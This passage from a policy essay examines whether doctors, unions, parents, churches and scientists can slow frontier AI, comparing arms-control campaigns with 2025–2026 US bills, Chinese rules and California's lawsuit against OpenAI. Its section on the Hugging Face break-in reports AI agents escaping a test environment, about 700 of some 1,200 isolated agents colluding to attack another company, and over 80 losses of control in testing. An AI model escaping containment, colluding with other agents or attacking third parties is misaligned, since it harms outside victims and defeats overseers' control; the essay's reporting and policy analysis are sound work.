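The 2023 open letter asking for a six-month pause had no effect on the industry's pace, according to The Decoder. Since then there have been a few signs that outsiders matter, but none is strong.

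California passed a law on frontier models in 2025, a year after the veto that SAG-AFTRA had opposed. The law requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns, but it does not limit what companies may train. Specialist AI policy groups led the campaign for it.

Outside groups also helped keep such state laws possible. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year federal block on state regulation of AI, after objections from child-safety groups, musicians, state officials and others. That December President Trump ordered his administration to challenge state AI laws in court and to draft a federal law overriding them. The order did not exempt state laws on frontier models from the proposed override, but it did exempt state child-safety laws, evidently because parents had become a constituency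 that the White House did not want to offend.

People who live near proposed data centres have more physical leverage, because frontier companies need land, water and electricity. Data Center Watch, which tracks local opposition, counted $64 billion of American projects that opponents helped to block or delay between May 2023 and March 2025. These residents may have delayed more computing power than any statement about superintelligence has, though most of them worry about bills, noise and water, and a company can often build elsewhere.

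The clearest slowdown came from inside a company. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, to January, to improve security and alignment. He said no incident had prompted the decision. Public alarm after Coxon's resignation may have made the decision easier, but nobody has shown that an outside group caused it. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that the delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days.

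### Counterparts in China

China has no independent unions or parents' movement that could campaign in the same way. The Communist Party controls the only legal union federation and supervises the recognised churches. People can still complain, and courts and officials sometimes respond. In 2024 the Beijing Internet Court awarded a voice actor 250,000 yuan after companies had sold an AI copy of her voice without her consent. In December 2025 the internet regulator published draft rules for chatbots that imitate people. The rules would require a human to take over when a user talked of suicide, and children would need a guardian's consent to use a chatbot for emotional companionship. American parents spent more than a year in court and at hearings to get similar protections, but they could criticise their government when it refused to provide them.

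The closest Chinese equivalents to the doctors are senior scientists. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Zhang Ya-Qin, a former president of the technology company Baidu, have joined Bengio and other Western researchers at meetings called the International Dialogues on AI Safety. They have signed joint statements on actions that no AI system should take, such as copying itself without permission. Like Chazov, they can do this only while their government tolerates it, and they may also have some access to its leaders. Xi Jinping wrote to Yao in 2024 praising his teaching and research, but there is no public evidence that Yao has used the connection to argue for limits on AI.

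## Whether the conditions carry over to frontier AI

No treaty limits frontier AI. The groups in the last two sections can try to influence a dialogue with China that the US government announced in September 2026, and several American bills, including a proposed ban on superintelligence.

### Bills in Congress and talks with China

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three main bills on frontier AI that members of Congress had put forward by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with the power to block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws.

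| Bill | Sponsors | Who would test the models | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Rep. Lori Trahan | Independent organisations | No binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Sen. Adam Schiff | Independent organisations | Developers would need approval before releasing a model |
| SAFE AI Act (draft) | Reps. Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy | Government staff inside the companies | Binding standards, liability and limits on pace |

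Only the SAFE AI Act, which has one Republican sponsor, Maloy, deals directly with the speed of development. It would let the regulator make a company set limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow and keep people supervising the work. Hashim and his co-authors think this would in effect allow a ban on fully automated AI research. Most of the measures would not start for 18 months.

None of these bills is close to becoming law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found in mid-September that none of the eleven had reached the House floor. Bills that Congress has not passed lapse when its term ends in early January, so the sponsors will have to reintroduce them with Democrats in control. The White House can act sooner. President Trump was resisting calls for more oversight in September, but a White House body called the SI Force has since told frontier developers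 to hire external safety auditors by 31 December.

Outside groups may already have affected these bills. An earlier House draft, the Great American AI Act, would have overridden many state laws on AI. Industry, civil society and labour groups all opposed the draft in June, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, judged that overriding state laws made an otherwise good bill harmful. The December bills leave stronger state laws in place. Many critics of the draft wanted this change, but nobody has traced it to the unions or any other group.

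A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would go much further. According to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, it would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written rules, and commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare with the penalties for illegally developing nuclear weapons. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, considered the bill unlikely to pass.

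Outside groups have less to work on internationally. Axios reported that the dialogue with China would include a channel for AI incidents. But what Trump and Xi reportedly agreed in Shenzhen in November did not appear in any written statement, so outside groups have no draft to amend. Other international meetings on AI have moved away from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption, according to CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*.

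### The nine conditions

Groups concerned with AI collectively meet most of the conditions that may have helped the doctors, but a different group usually meets each one, whereas the ICRC met several itself.

Doctors can still speak with authority about the consequences of AI when those consequences are illnesses. A psychiatrist, for example, can explain how a delusion develops and what makes it worse. Nobody can speak with comparable authority about what would follow if people lost control of a very powerful AI system, because there are no cases to study.

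Parents have held evidence that nobody else outside the companies had. The Raines made their son's conversations with ChatGPT public through their lawsuit, but they could not have learned from those conversations how OpenAI trained the model.

Churches come closest to having no stake in the outcome. Pope Leo has no product to sell and no job to lose to AI, while doctors and unions have jobs to protect and many staff at AI labs own shares in their employers.

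Computer scientists have colleagues on the opposing side. Yoshua Bengio in the West and Andrew Yao in China have signed joint statements, as Lown and Chazov did across the Cold War blocs.

Access to leaders is more uneven. Several current employees of AI companies, including a researcher on OpenAI's safety team, publicly endorsed the superintelligence ban, and Sanders used their statements to promote it. But he already agreed with them, much as Austria already agreed with the doctors about nuclear weapons.

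Staff at AI laboratories have more power to refuse to cooperate than doctors had, as OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 by threatening to leave. That power will shrink if AI models take over the work of building new models, which the leading companies are trying to achieve.

The Future of Life Institute's demand for a ban on superintelligence is simple to state but hard to write into law. The Sanders bill covers any system that can "match or exceed human cognitive performance" across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Models already on sale match people at many tasks, so a court might apply the ban to them.

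No international forum could bind the leading AI countries against their will. The UN General Assembly could call a conference that decides by vote, as it did on nuclear weapons, but the United States and China could stay away. California comes closest to a forum without a veto. Many of the frontier AI companies are based there, and the state passed its frontier AI law in 2025 without the consent of Congress or the White House.

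The comparison is weakest on how much military capability governments would give up. They expect advanced AI to help them break into networks, plan operations and design weapons, so limiting it could mean a significant loss. In the weapons cases, this condition matched the results more closely than any other, and it fits what has happened with AI so far. Governments have passed rules on children's chatbots, which don't affect military capability, but not limits on training.

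Governments could still change their estimate of what they would lose by giving up the most powerful AI systems. American generals thought little of germ weapons because they were unpredictable, which made it easier for Nixon to give the weapons up. If officials came to believe that nobody could reliably control the most powerful AI systems, they would expect to lose less by giving them up. So evidence about control may matter more to governments than another description of catastrophe.

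### Objections to the comparison

Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. She sorted them into four subjects: the early years of the bomb, rivalry between great powers, international institutions, and domestic safety regulation. None of these subjects concerns professions or citizens' movements. The closest material she describes is some discussion of expert communities in arms control and a study of the physicist Leó Szilárd, who tried to persuade colleagues to keep nuclear fission research secret. No title in her reference list mentions doctors or the peace movement.

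Her method may partly explain the gap. She searched for terms such as "arms control" and "nonproliferation", and she excluded works about extending existing law to AI weapons, where campaigners are prominent. Even so, researchers who compare AI with nuclear weapons seem to have paid little attention to outsiders who tried to influence nuclear weapons policy.

Critics of the analogy argue that nuclear technology and AI are too different. Hatz replies that comparing them can still be useful, because it can show that a nuclear policy would fail for AI. Several of the differences affect what outside groups could achieve.

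A weapon has one purpose, but the same AI model can both plan lessons and break into a server. Few people lost anything when governments banned mines, whereas a broad ban on AI would take useful products away from millions. The Chemical Weapons Convention dealt with a similar problem by prohibiting toxic chemicals according to their purpose and sending inspectors to civilian factories. However, its inspectors can test for a particular substance, while a dangerous skill in an AI model may be inseparable from the useful ones.

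Doctors who warned of nuclear war and laser blindness were forecasting harm, as are people who now warn of an AI catastrophe. But few people disputed what a bomb or a laser would do to the body, whereas experts still disagree about whether an AI catastrophe is likely at all. Several works in Hatz's review contrast this disagreement with the agreement about danger that followed Hiroshima. Campaigners can best respond by collecting evidence of smaller AI failures that have already happened.

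Outside groups are still needed even though AI's makers are raising the alarm themselves, because outsiders can judge whether the rules the companies accept are strong enough. By September 2026, Dario Amodei, Sam Altman and Elon Musk had all called for more oversight, and Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reported that technology executives were urging the United Nations to act. But insiders' warnings have a poor record on their own. Szilárd's efforts to limit the danger had at best limited or ambiguous success, according to a study by the AI researcher Katja Grace, which Hatz reviewed. A company can also ask for regulation and then lobby for a weak version. Schiff (2026), in *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, welcomed the companies' requests but wanted a law that would bind all of them.

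Private firms build frontier AI, while treaties bind states, but states can apply treaties to firms through their own laws, as they do with chemical companies. Private development also gives outsiders some tools that the doctors lacked. Nobody could force the Pentagon to give up a missile by suing it, but people can sue an AI company, and insurers can refuse to cover it. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) treats liability for severe harm as the way to attach real consequences to a developer's other duties.

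Compliance is hard to check because software is easy to copy and hide. One work on nuclear verification that Hatz reviewed suggests that the problem might be manageable if inspectors counted specialised chips. Another points out that chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and that controlling them does little once a company has released a trained model. Domestic checks are a smaller task, since the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier laboratories, few enough for a government to assess directly. But American evaluators could not enter a Chinese laboratory without an agreement, and the two governments have not negotiated one. A country could also break such an agreement in secret, as the Soviet Union did when it ran a vast biological weapons programme while belonging to the Biological Weapons Convention.

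AI also moves faster than the campaigns did. Six years passed between the report on Cambodia's landmines and the treaty, and an AI company would replace its main model many times in that period. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes independent verification, accepts that the technology changes faster than the law. In an endorsement of the FRONTIER Act published by Capitol Releases, he proposed relying on competing independent verifiers instead of fixed rules. That would let standards change faster, but verifiers competing for the companies' business might be lenient to win it.

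A better reply is that governments sometimes act quickly after a crisis. The 1963 test ban came ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, and Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention within weeks of the Ghouta attack. Both agreements built on years of earlier work, so campaigners need a text ready before a crisis comes. The objection still has force, because an AI crisis might leave less time to respond than Kennedy had.

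### The Hugging Face break-in

Advocates of regulation got a documented failure on 21 July 2026, when OpenAI disclosed that its agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the computers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The state of California later said the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI told the state that it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face reported the attack.

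Outsiders investigated it within weeks. Two staff members of METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days investigating at OpenAI. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents meant to be isolated had been in contact with each other and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

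The investigators took no payment, and OpenAI gave them more than a thousand unredacted transcripts. But the company could remove non-public information from their report, and its investigation process and planned remedies were outside their remit. They depended on the company whose agents had carried out the attack, whereas the UN's specialists in 1984 did not need Iraq's permission to examine Iranian soldiers. The week after OpenAI disclosed the attack, METR had called for independent investigations of serious incidents to become routine. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other cases of misbehaviour across all the major AI companies.

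The break-in probably did not prompt the two AI bills introduced in Congress soon afterwards, on 23 July. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced by two representatives, would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to throttle, suspend or shut them down, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026). The other bill was the first version of the FRONTIER Act. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that it came seven weeks after a discussion draft, so work on it had started before the attack. Two days is also very little time to write the Kill Switch Act. Bullock dates Washington's change of mood to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model and its unusual hacking abilities.

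The December bills are better evidence of influence. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties, as happened to Hugging Face. In September, Schiff had cited developers' loss of control over "rogue collusive AI agents" as a reason to legislate. The attack probably helped strengthen the bills, though so did that autumn's resignations and public alarm.

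The break-in differs from the surgeons' injury data in two ways. First, nobody was hurt, so campaigners have no patient to describe. Second, it can persuade some governments that AI agents are valuable, even as it persuades others that they are unsafe. Photographs of amputees gave generals no reason to want more mines, but an official who reads that AI agents broke into a well-defended company may conclude that his own country needs such agents.

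State officials have gone further than Congress. A coalition of 15 states demanded transparency from OpenAI, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. California already had some influence over the company because its attorney general, Rob Bonta, had helped oversee OpenAI's restructuring the year before, according to The Standard's *California builds AI oversight unit and presses on xAI investigation*. Bonta sued on 16 November.

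In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, California argues that the Hugging Face attack was foreseeable because OpenAI used a flawed environment to test models it knew to be dangerous. The state calls this a public nuisance, an old legal category for conduct that endangers the community. Attorney General Bonta wants a judge to make the company change its practices and give up any profits from them, according to Boone (2026) in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out over a problem that every major laboratory has identified, and that it had published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards.

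Nuisance law does not require anyone to have been injured, so the case could lead to a binding order over a near miss without a new statute. Even so, more states have sued over injuries. At least eight were already suing OpenAI over harm they say ChatGPT did to children and adults.

OpenAI told the California attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. This is the nearest thing to a casualty count for this kind of failure, but it is hard to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many tests the company ran, how serious most of the cases were, or whether its rivals would have counted them in the same way. Coupland and Korver, by contrast, reported how many mine patients they had, how each was injured and what happened to them.

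The state accuses OpenAI of answering its subpoenas with public material, blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case goes far enough for the two sides to exchange evidence, the judge could order the company to hand over the rest. A settlement, like the one Character.AI reached with Megan Garcia and other families, would probably leave those records private.
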